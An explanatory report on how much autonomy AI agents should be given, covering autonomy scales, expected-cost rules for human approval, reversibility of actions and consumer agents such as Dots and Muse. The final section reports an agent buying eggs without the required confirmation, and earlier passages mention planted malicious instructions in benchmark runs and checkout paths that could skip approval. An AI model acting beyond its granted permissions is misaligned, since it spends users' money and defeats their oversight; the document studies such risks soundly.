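# How much autonomy AI systems should be allowed, from consumer products to critical infrastructure

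## What does it mean for an AI system to act on its own?

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. A household might use an agent to reorder groceries, and one week it buys twice as much milk as anyone will drink. A water company might connect the same software to a treatment plant, where it raises the target level of chlorine in the water leaving the plant. The steps are nearly identical, since in both cases the software reads data, chooses a number and sends it to another computer. But the extra milk costs the household a few dollars, whereas water with the wrong amount of chlorine can reach thousands of homes before anyone at the plant notices. The household and the water company therefore have good reasons to let the agent do different amounts on its own, however good the software is. In each setting,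 someone has to decide the agent's *permitted autonomy*, meaning the degree of autonomy they authorise it to use there.

### Agents, autonomy and infrastructure

The word "agent" has no standard definition. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), OpenAI emphasizes that the system completes a task independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and tool use. A rigid script that includes a language model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. This difference matters little for deciding what a system should be permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses what the definitions have in common and describes an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. It is doubtful whether a chatbot that only answers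 questions about milk fits this description, but one that can also buy milk with a payment card clearly does.

*Autonomy* is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding on or approving them. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which developers designed an agent to run without its user's involvement. Their "user" can be another AI, since agents now hand work to each other. An agent that waits for a second AI's approval before each payment therefore gets the same rating as one that waits for a human's, so anyone relying on the rating also needs to know who approves the agent's actions.

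The chlorine example differs from the milk example partly because of the machinery involved. A water plant runs on *operational technology*, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's *operational technology* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as examples, and NIST notes elsewhere that all critical infrastructures use operational technology. *Critical infrastructure* means the systems that vital services depend on, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. US law, in the text that govinfo reproduces, limits the term to systems whose loss would be debilitating for national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The heating controls in an office block are operational technology too, but they would not meet that definition.

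Some of these machines can hurt people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with counterparts in six other countries, gives dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples. It describes where AI is typically used in a plant by means of the Purdue Model, a diagram that stacks equipment from sensors and valves at the bottom to the business network at the top. Near the machinery, AI mostly means predictive models that detect a failing pump or an unusual reading, though some local controllers also use small models to balance loads or hold equipment in a safe state. Language models are typically used at the top, in the business offices, perhaps on data exported from the plant. A language-model agent that writes a chlorine setting to a controller would depart from that pattern.

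### Three scales and what each one measures

The best-known scale of autonomy has ten levels, which later writers condensed from a table in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the human, at level 8 it reports only if asked, at level 9 it reports only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

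The list measures how labour is divided within one decision. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) note in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the original table's title restricts it to "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers later applied it to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Applying it so broadly is misleading, because almost any machine looks fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the robot cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race run by the US military's research agency. Their designers meant them to be fully autonomous on the course, but the same cars might have been far from autonomous if asked to go to the store for groceries. A car that failed the race because it could not handle traffic would count as "fully autonomous" again if its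 task were only to follow an empty road. A claim of full autonomy therefore means little unless it specifies the task and, for a system that runs continuously, the length of time.

They also object that the levels may not be in order. At level 3, the computer narrows the choice to a few options. If the plant's operator picks from three dosing plans and has no other way of knowing what plans exist, the software that did the filtering has made much of the decision, and the operator has less control than one would expect at such a low level.

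For driving, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body that writes many vehicle standards, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels describe who performs the "dynamic driving task", which ANSI (2018), the US standards federation, explains as the real-time operating and tactical work of driving in traffic, excluding strategic choices such as where to go. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole task while it is engaged; below that, the human still does part of it. A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers built it for, so a car that drives itself only on certain roads in good weather can still rank high. SAE specifies that "role" means the role the design assigns, so a level describes what the designers expect of the person in the seat,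 whether or not the person does it. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

Feng and colleagues define the levels of their scale for software agents by what is left for the user to do. To show that the levels do not depend on the software, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same (the user wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI) and vary only how the user and agent interact. An *operator* plans the research and asks the agent for a search query or a summary. A *collaborator* splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* gives feedback on the agent's plan and progress but cannot take over the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential step. An *observer* receives a finished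 report. The table below gives the controls they require at each level, with hypothetical examples from the grocery order and the water plant.

| Role of the user | Controls the user must have | Grocery agent | Water-plant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work; the agent acts only when called on or approved | Finds the cheapest oats when the shopper asks | Summarises last week's chlorine readings on request |
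| Collaborator | Can hand work over and take it back; both see the progress | Fills a basket that the shopper is also editing | Drafts a maintenance schedule alongside an engineer, who can take over any part |
| Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Plans the week's meals and asks about tastes and budget | Plans filter cleaning and asks which tank the plant can spare |
| Approver | Approves consequential actions and can set which ones need approval | Fills the basket and waits for a yes before paying | Prepares a new chlorine setting and waits for a yes before sending it |
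| Observer | An emergency off switch | Orders and pays; the shopper can read the log | Changes the setting itself; staff can read the log |

### Approval, supervision and neither

For most practical purposes, the main difference between levels on these scales is when a person has a say. With *prior approval*, often called "human in the loop", an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. This is level 5 of the ten, and it is also the approver's role in Feng's scheme, but that approver sees only the actions that somebody, or the agent itself, has classed as consequential. Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may have trouble identifying those actions.

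*Supervision*, or "human on the loop", means that the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. Level 6, the time-limited veto, is a borderline case. The dialogue box on the operator's screen might look almost the same as at the level below, prior approval, but the system now acts unless the operator objects. If the operator is on the phone, the chlorine stays unchanged under prior approval, but the change goes through once the veto window closes. Johnson and colleagues noticed a gap in how this level is defined. The fuller description has the computer inform the human in plenty of time to stop it, which assumes that someone is following along, yet the accompanying list of functions doesn't include "stop". At level 7, where the computer acts and then reports, the person is supervising only if the report arrives in time to act on it, as when a shopper can still cancel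 an order before the van leaves.

An AI system can also operate with no person approving or watching its individual decisions. The observer role may seem equivalent, but published versions of it differ in what the observer can do. In Feng's version, the observer can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but cannot give the agent instructions or alter its course. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the same five levels for public offices and other regulated settings, and its observer "monitors and can intervene". Two vendors could therefore both truthfully advertise level 5 but differ on whether a person can do more than shut the agent off, which is the first thing a plant manager would ask. The off switch stops only the agent, and the plant keeps running on whatever settings the agent last sent. If nobody reads the logs, the agent is running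 unobserved, even if someone has been assigned the observer role.

### One system at several levels

Each of these ratings can apply to just part of a product. SAE assigns its levels to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a single trip. The grocery agent might restock milk without asking, wait for approval on anything over fifty dollars, and be unable to change the delivery address. At the water plant, a single agent might raise alarms on its own but only propose chlorine settings.

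Safin and Balta describe a system whose level of autonomy changes from one item to the next. A public-sector organisation receives PDFs, emails and receipts, and software works out which unit is responsible for each, writes a summary and emails it to that unit. The designers considered a *checkpoint*, a fixed pause at which an expert confirms every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, they left the checkpoint out and used *escalation*, in which items go to an expert if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold (level 4) and are otherwise sent with no human involved (level 5).

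Checkpoints and escalation differ in who or what decides when a human gets involved. With a checkpoint, the designer decides in advance, and an auditor can look up where the reviews happen. With escalation, the decision depends on the software's own estimate of its reliability, so an item that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence never reaches the expert. Safin and Balta report neither the threshold nor the share of misdirected items, so their example shows that such a system is possible but not how often it errs. That may be fine for misrouted receipts, but a water company would want those numbers before copying the design.

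### What a system can do, may do and can reach

People who argue about AI autonomy often confuse three things that can vary separately, the most obvious of which is ability. Johnson and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the word "autonomy", which in everyday use covers both self-sufficiency (a Roomba can vacuum a room without help) and self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. They illustrate self-directedness with the Mars rover, which NASA's engineers controlled closely. A machine may have a lot of one and very little of the other.

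Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability in AI agents, calling autonomy a design decision. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. No experiment supports this argument, but the examples are hard to dispute. To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then adds more help in each round until the agent reaches a pass mark. The amount of help determines the agent's autonomy level. But an agent that stops and waits for approval will fail the solo round, and so will one that is bad at the work. The level alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is cautious by design or just weak. Feng and colleagues also propose that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which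 would cap the level at which an agent is permitted to operate.

Limits on what automated systems are permitted to do predate language models. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard for human factors, reproduces the ten levels in plain words and advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. The chapter separately advises designers to automate only the functions that machines perform well. Under this guidance, even a system that performs a function well should only suggest an option when the task carries greater uncertainty and risk.

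The remaining distinction is how far a system's actions reach and whether anyone can undo them. Safin and Balta call this *agency* and give it five levels of its own.

1. The model only reasons and writes about material that someone has supplied.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as code in a sealed-off test environment, with no access to outside systems.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
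4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to reverse, such as a draft or a pending record.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

They argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A payment that the shopper approved is as hard to recover as one that the agent made unprompted. The model doesn't determine an agent's reach either, because an organisation can give the same model read-only access to a database in one department and write access in another. Feng and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent does sums all day without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool. It has high autonomy but can affect almost nothing.

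This gives designers something to adjust besides the human's role. They can *fence* a tool so that it rejects any request outside set bounds, whatever the model attempts, as with a chlorine controller that refuses values above a fixed maximum. Or they can *stage* a change, writing it first to a provisional record that someone must promote before it takes effect, which turns a level 5 action into a level 4 one. Safin and Balta argue that reach and autonomy should trade off, so that the less chance people have to correct an agent, the less it can alter. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to a dashboard can run nearly unattended, since it cannot touch an official record. An agent that can issue formal notices is workable if a human triggers each one. They see the greatest value, but also the highest barriers, in combining wide reach with high autonomy. Their curves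 showing the trade-off are a sketch, and they say they assume no formal relationship.

The trade-off is persuasive, but their scale suits document systems better than physical equipment. They rate emails sent from the document system as reversible, reasoning that a human recipient will notice a mistake and correct it. That is reasonable for a receipt sent to the wrong desk, but less so for an attachment with private data that someone there has already read. The difficulty is worse with physical equipment, because restoring a setting does not undo its effects. On a scale of write operations, a chlorine setting looks like level 4 because an operator can type the old value back in within seconds, but the water dosed in the meantime is already in the pipes.

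## How does the cost of an error set the acceptable level of autonomy?

Whoever decides what an AI agent may do at a water plant has to weigh how bad a wrong chlorine setting would be, as well as how often the agent will choose one. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) ask designers to consider first how a proposed level of automation would affect the people working with it, such as their workload and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong decision would be. They define risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. They accept high levels of automation where risk is low, and also in emergencies that leave a person no time to respond, as when a nuclear power station lowers its control rods automatically.

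Multiplying the harm of an error by its probability gives the expected harm, but deciding whether a human check is worthwhile also requires comparing the system's options. Horvitz made this comparison in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype. LookOut read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. Horvitz gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the software picks the option with the highest expected utility. The numbers below are invented, but they follow Horvitz's pattern, in which asking is less of a nuisance than acting wrongly but less helpful than acting rightly.

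| | User wants an appointment | User does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing if the chance that the user wants an appointment is below one third, ask if it is between one third and two thirds, and act if it is above two thirds. Horvitz points out that these thresholds depend on context. A user who is concentrating on something else will find an unwanted window more annoying, and if the value of that outcome drops from 0.2 to 0, the software should be 75% sure before it acts.

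LookOut's worst possible error was opening a calendar the user didn't want. *CATWAY* (2026) applies a similar three-way choice to robots, which can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. With the paper's example costs, the chance that a command is unsafe weighs 18 times as much as the chance that it is clear. If those were the only two possibilities, the robot would execute a command only when the chance that it was unsafe was below 1 in 19.

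### A rule for prior approval

LookOut's user knew whether they wanted an appointment, so asking them was a good way to find out. A supervisor at a water plant may not know whether a chlorine setting is right. A rule for prior approval has to allow for this, and it needs seven quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent's action is wrong
- *L*, the loss from a wrong action that nobody can undo, plus the cost of undoing the rest
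- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- *c*, the cost of the review, which is mostly the reviewer's time
- *w*, the cost of waiting for the reviewer's answer
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer blocks a right action
- *b*, the benefit lost when that happens

Suppose first that the agent acts alone. It is right with probability 1 − *p*, which produces the benefit *b*, and wrong with probability *p*, which causes the loss *L*. On average, an action is worth (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *L*.

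Now add a reviewer. A wrong action gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss shrinks to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. A right action goes ahead only if the reviewer lets it, so the expected benefit shrinks too, to (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *b*. Every action, right or wrong, now also costs *c* + *w*. Subtracting the first total from the second shows that prior approval pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b*

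The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents on average, and the right side is what the organisation pays to prevent it.

Two papers give simpler rules for when a system should act without review. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) in effect assumes that the reviewer is always right and that waiting costs nothing. An agent should then act only if its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of asking and *L* is the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, that chance must be above 75%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads fields from financial documents, gives a rule that allows for errors that remain after review. These errors matter when reviewers redo the work instead of just approving it. If a clerk retypes every field and mistypes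 1% of them, the retyping will, on balance, add errors to any field that the software reads correctly more than 99% of the time.

The term with *f* is easy to forget because a blocked good action leaves no damage to investigate. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) includes an equivalent term when it compares people with machines at detecting failures. It weights both false alarms and misses by their costs and by how often failures occur. The cases below set *f* to zero to simplify the arithmetic, which slightly favours review.

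### Three invented cases

All the figures in this table are made up.

| | Shop refund | Grid switching order | Emergency disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong (*p*) | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance the reviewer catches it (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss (*L*) | £40 | £5 million | £5 million |
| Loss prevented per review | £0.64 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Cost of review (*c*) | £1 | £200 | £200 |
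| Cost of waiting (*w*) | none | none | £1 million |
| Does prior approval pay? | No | Yes | No |

The refund agent should work without approval, even though it is wrong twenty times as often as the grid agent. Paying someone £1 to prevent 64p of mistaken refunds wastes money. The grid agent's switching orders, which open or close switches to reroute power, are nearly always right, but a mistake is so expensive that a £200 review saves twenty times its cost on average.

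The emergency disconnection has the same error rate and stakes as the ordinary switching order, but delay adds to the damage. For example, a live cable may be lying in a street, and the damage grows every minute until someone cuts the power. Waiting for approval costs £1 million and saves £4,000. High stakes therefore don't always mean less autonomy. In this example, the agent should act without waiting for approval whenever waiting costs more than £3,800, though a person should still watch and be able to restore the supply. An operator who dislikes approvals has a motive to call everything an emergency, so the estimate of *w* should be checked as carefully as the estimate of *p*.

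Aviation researchers made the same point long before language models. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, note that Sheridan and Parasuraman's method considers only a decision's accuracy, and that in many systems its speed matters too. They describe Inagaki's (1999) analysis of cases that leave little time to respond, such as an engine failure just before the plane reaches the speed at which a pilot can no longer safely abandon takeoff.

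Developers of AI agents often use a cruder test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises an agent to escalate to a person if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action exceeds a spending limit. An agent following that advice would leave the cable live while it waited for an answer, if its designers had classed disconnections as irreversible. It would also ask before sending even a trivial email, because the guide lists emails among irreversible actions. But the test doesn't require anyone to estimate *p* or *L* for each action, so a small business that knows neither might reasonably prefer it.

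Neither *c* nor *w* is fixed. If one person answers questions from several agents, each question delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for a missing piece of information, ask a shared human for it, or get on with other parts of the task. They prove that no policy based on each task in isolation is optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on what else is waiting. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18–31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the human's answers are always correct, so it leaves out *d*. Still, it suggests that a review costing £200 on a quiet afternoon might cost far more during a storm, when every agent on the grid has a question.

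### When the reviewer catches almost nothing

The share of errors that reviewers catch has to be measured, and the 80% in the table shouldn't be taken as typical. Suppose that the person approving ordinary switching orders sees hundreds of near-identical requests and catches only 3% of the wrong ones. The review then prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.03 × £5 million, or £150, but still costs £200. At these figures, the review costs more than it saves whenever *d* is below 4%.

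This does not necessarily mean that the agent should issue switching orders on its own, because the formula compares only acting with approval and acting without it. It leaves out Horvitz's third option, doing nothing. For simplicity, suppose that the control-room staff make no mistakes and that a correct order from the agent saves £3,000 compared with leaving the job to them.

| Arrangement | Average gain or loss per order |
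|---|---|
| Agent acts, attentive reviewer (*d* = 0.8) | gain of about £1,800 |
| Agent acts, inattentive reviewer (*d* = 0.03) | loss of about £2,050 |
| Agent acts alone | loss of about £2,000 |
| Staff issue the order themselves | £0 |

Dropping the useless review saves about £50 an order, and taking away the agent's power to issue orders saves about £2,000 more. An attentive reviewer made the agent worth using. Until the company finds a better check to replace that reviewer, it should let the agent do no more than draft orders. Letting the agent act alone would make sense only if a correct order were worth more than about £5,000.

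The company could also reduce *L* with Safin and Balta's fence, a limit built into the tool that holds whatever the model attempts. If the control system rejected any order from the agent that could cause more than £50,000 of damage, the expected loss would fall to £50 an order. Even a perfect reviewer would then prevent less loss per order than the £200 a review costs, so the agent could issue the permitted orders without review. Limiting the damage is often more promising than urging tired reviewers to pay attention, provided the limit holds in practice.

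### How much of the loss can anyone undo?

A reliable way to undo an action reduces the expected loss much as a more accurate agent would, because it makes *L* smaller. If the shop can recover a mistaken £40 refund for 50p, the mistake costs only 50p, and each review prevents less than a penny of loss on average.

An undo button doesn't guarantee that an action can be fully reversed, however. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The earlier state must have been recorded in full. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state, which is why deleting a public message doesn't undo it. A change to the chlorine setting fails this last condition as soon as treated water reaches a customer. Even a perfect backup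 can do damage. In the paper's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that someone else had made since.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents can call into five classes by how reversible their effects are. The tools came from servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. About 62% of the tools only read information. Of the other 203, 115 went into the least reversible class, which also includes any disclosure to outsiders. Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft ratings with an AI's help, and only 75 stayed the same. Of the 73 that changed, 67 moved to a less reversible class. Anyone who sets *L* low because a tool is supposed to be reversible will probably be wrong fairly often, usually by setting it too low.

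They also tested having the system save a copy of a private file before the agent adds text to it, so that the action no longer needs approval. In a replay of recorded runs, 15 actions qualified, and the saved copies restored all 15 files exactly. By the formula, approval was unnecessary for these actions. But 14 of the 15 came from runs in which the benchmark's designers had planted malicious instructions for the agent. A person asked to approve one of those actions might have noticed that something was wrong with the agent, and *p* × *d* × *L* for a single action doesn't include that benefit.

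Recovery can also cost more than anyone planned. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, distinguishes an optimistic measure, the lowest cost of a successful recovery, from a pessimistic one, the cost of the worst course that recovery could take. An agent would ask a person before acting unless the pessimistic measure had an acceptable upper limit. The pessimistic measure seems right for a water plant, because the plant can't count on the lowest-cost recovery, in which an operator notices a chlorine error within a minute.

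### When *p* is a guess

The agent's own estimate is the most convenient source for *p*, but it is a poor one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or passed the case to a human. When the researchers gave the models a simple statistical rule's accuracy on similar cases, the models' thresholds for acting varied widely. GPT-5-mini tended to act once accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to wait until about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

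Without that information, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and they overestimated it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate (80%) was close to its actual score (78%), but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact figures will have changed, but another result is more likely to last. The researchers trained one model to work out the expected cost before deciding. It then chose correctly in practically every test where they supplied the accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it had to estimate the accuracy itself. The model learned the arithmetic easily, but its estimates of *p* limited how well it chose.

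A company also can't take *p* from somebody else's system, because the right choice depends on the accuracy of its own. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes a robot that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, who answers correctly 80% of the time. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, acting costs 7.0 units on average and asking costs 5.4, so it should ask, even about a fault that a better robot could easily diagnose. If its diagnoses are right 80% of the time, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8, so it should act.

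The decision doesn't always need a precise *p*. With an attentive reviewer, the £200 review of a switching order is worth its cost as long as the agent gets more than 1 order in 20,000 wrong, so the grid company only needs to know whether the error rate is above or below that threshold. Showing that the rate is below it would take tens of thousands of orders, and the company should keep the review until it has that evidence. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes in its guidance for inspectors that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. These events dominate *p* × *L* in critical infrastructure.

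### Errors that spread and errors that repeat

An agent may build on its own earlier mistakes or act on another agent's, which the calculation so far leaves out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this by letting the harm per action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If errors don't spread, it is best to review every action when the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. If they do spread, it can be best to review only some. In the book's example, an unreviewed action does a third as much harm as a review costs, so the simple rule would be to review nothing, but the best choice is to review about a fifth of the actions. This saves only about 3% compared with no review. The saving would grow if errors spread faster, as they might in a power grid, where one failure can set off others.

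Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models. Imagine that the grid agent runs at 1,000 substations and each copy issues one order. If the copies err independently, about one of the thousand orders goes wrong, at a cost of £5 million. If they all share a single flaw, there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that every order goes wrong at once, at a cost of £5 billion. The average loss is £5 million either way, so the formula treats the two situations as equal, though almost everyone living on that grid would prefer the first. The second is probably even worse than these figures suggest, since a thousand simultaneous failures would leave no working substations to take up the load, and the total damage would exceed £5 billion. A second copy of the same model also makes a poor reviewer, because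 it may well share the flaw, and then *d* is close to zero for the errors that flaw causes.

### Losses that fall on other people

A shopper who lets an agent order groceries chooses its level of autonomy and pays for its mistakes, but a grid company chooses the level for everyone connected to the grid. Suppose a wrong switching order costs £5 million in total. The company pays £100,000 of this in compensation, and its customers bear the rest in spoiled stock, lost work and perhaps injuries. The review now saves the company only £80 and costs it £200. A company that considers only its own accounts will therefore drop the review, even though it prevents £4,000 of loss in total, and will do the same whenever it bears less than 5% of the damage. This can happen without anyone at the company being careless or malicious. The *L* in the formula has to be the whole loss, and someone outside the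 company may have to insist on that.

Under HSE's guidance on health and safety risks, employers must consider the danger to the public, including people who live near a site, as well as to their own workers, and may not take into account whether their particular firm can afford a precaution. If a firm protects its staff by pumping fumes out of the building, it must subtract the added risk to people outside from the benefit it claims. By the same reasoning, a company that saves money by removing an approval step should count the risk it has passed to its customers.

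British safety law also departs from the plain comparison of expected costs. An employer may reject a precaution only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it removes. HSE describes this as a bias on the side of safety that should increase with the risk, but gives no formula for its size. A 2004 draft of its cost-benefit principles, held by the association of British pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2004), mentions rules of thumb that HSE's nuclear inspectors used. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they could be up to twice the benefits if the risk was low and ten times if it was high. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* points out that gross disproportion conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a safety measure only if the benefits at least equal the costs.

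There are decent reasons for the bias. The expected-cost rule treats one £5 million disaster as equal to 125,000 mistaken refunds of £40. But a shop can learn from its first hundred bad refunds and fix the agent, whereas a town may get no second chance after a disaster. An irreversible error also can't be undone if *p* turns out to have been ten times too low. HSE says society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and it wants judgments of disproportion to reflect this. However, money spent on a very expensive precaution in one place isn't available for a cheaper one elsewhere that would save more lives.

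The choice of test can change what an agent may do. Suppose the £5 million in the ordinary switching order example stands for injuries and deaths, and the reviewer is attentive. On expected cost, the best arrangement is to let the agent issue orders subject to approval, which gains about £1,800 per order. Under HSE's guidance, however, employers should choose the option that leaves the least risk, as long as its cost isn't grossly disproportionate. Leaving the orders to staff gives up £3,000 of savings per order but removes £5,000 of expected harm, so the cost isn't disproportionate, and the agent would not be allowed to issue orders even with a good reviewer.

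## What may a consumer's AI agent do without asking?

Most people who ever choose how much autonomy to give an agent will do so for shopping and email, where a typical mistake does little harm, mostly to the person who made the choice. In September 2026 Meta released Muse and OpenAI released Dots, personal agents that offer this choice to the general public. Each agent has its own computer in the cloud, keeps working between conversations, and uses whichever apps its owner connects. OpenAI first offered Dots only on its Pro plan. On 2 December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

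### Where Dots and Muse stop to ask

A dot looks for work even when nobody has given it any. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells workflow software, describes how a dot reads through its owner's connected apps in the background. OpenAI gives it read-only tools for this, so it could read a calendar but not move a meeting. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example. A dot notices that a TV its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the owner says yes. In both examples the agent finds the task and does nearly all the work, and the person makes one decision at the end.

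OpenAI has a stricter procedure for spending money. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) promises a security check for every purchase and says that the agent never gets the user's actual card details. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet then charges the card using a payment token, a stand-in for the card number. A spending cap would add little, since the user sees each total before paying. But OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", after setting spending limits, categories of goods or time periods. The cap will then replace the user's approval of each purchase as the main control on spending.

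Muse also stops before it sends an email or spends money, and it pays with a card generated for each transaction, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. It differs from other agents in that a second AI agent, Sentinel, enforces its rules. Meta runs Sentinel on the same cloud computer as Muse but separate from it, and Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's claim that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel can let an action through, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can grant reading and writing separately, for example by letting Muse read their email but not send any (Tom's Guide, *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*). They can also limit a permission to one task or transaction.

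Approving a login is more open-ended than approving a payment. A dot needs its user's approval to log in with a saved password, but Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), from a small security news site, notes that it then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that the model doesn't see a password that comes from the password manager 1Password, but the dot can still use the account. A person who approves a login to an airline's website is agreeing to whatever the dot does there next, within its other rules, rather than to a known purchase such as a $40 order. Many shop accounts also have a card stored in them. If an agent paid with that card, the purchase might never reach Wallet's fingerprint check, and the user would be relying on the agent to stop on its own. The same worry applies to Muse, because an approval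 step protects the user only if every checkout path includes it, and PPC Land reports that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three separate paths.

### Defaults and how to change them

The companies describe their agents' limits as the user's choice. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they decide what a dot does on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences about when a dot may act, and a separate check that runs before it acts. Users can also choose which websites a dot may open, under "Cloud browser" in ChatGPT's settings.

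Users can sometimes make finer choices for connected apps. According to Todoist, a to-do list company, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it changes anything through the Todoist plugin, and users can change how often it asks. Adding a task is easy to undo, so this default is probably too cautious for most people. But people may also switch off prompts they need. Giri and Raina report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) that, in a week of data from Amazon's coding tool Kiro, users approved 97.1% of permission requests and started 13.4% of sessions with approvals off entirely. Software developers aren't typical consumers, but shoppers are probably no more patient with prompts.

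OpenAI's limits were tighter a year earlier. When it launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, a spokesperson told Sherwood News that OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before making online purchases and, for the time being, to refuse high-risk tasks like banking. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a database at MIT, also lists a "watch mode" that required the user to oversee sensitive tasks. Users waited for a result while that agent worked, but a dot works around the clock, so its user can't be expected to watch it and relies instead on rules set beforehand.

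### What has gone wrong so far

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31 with fees without asking him first, even though OpenAI had told users to rely on that confirmation step. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked and said it would improve the safeguard.

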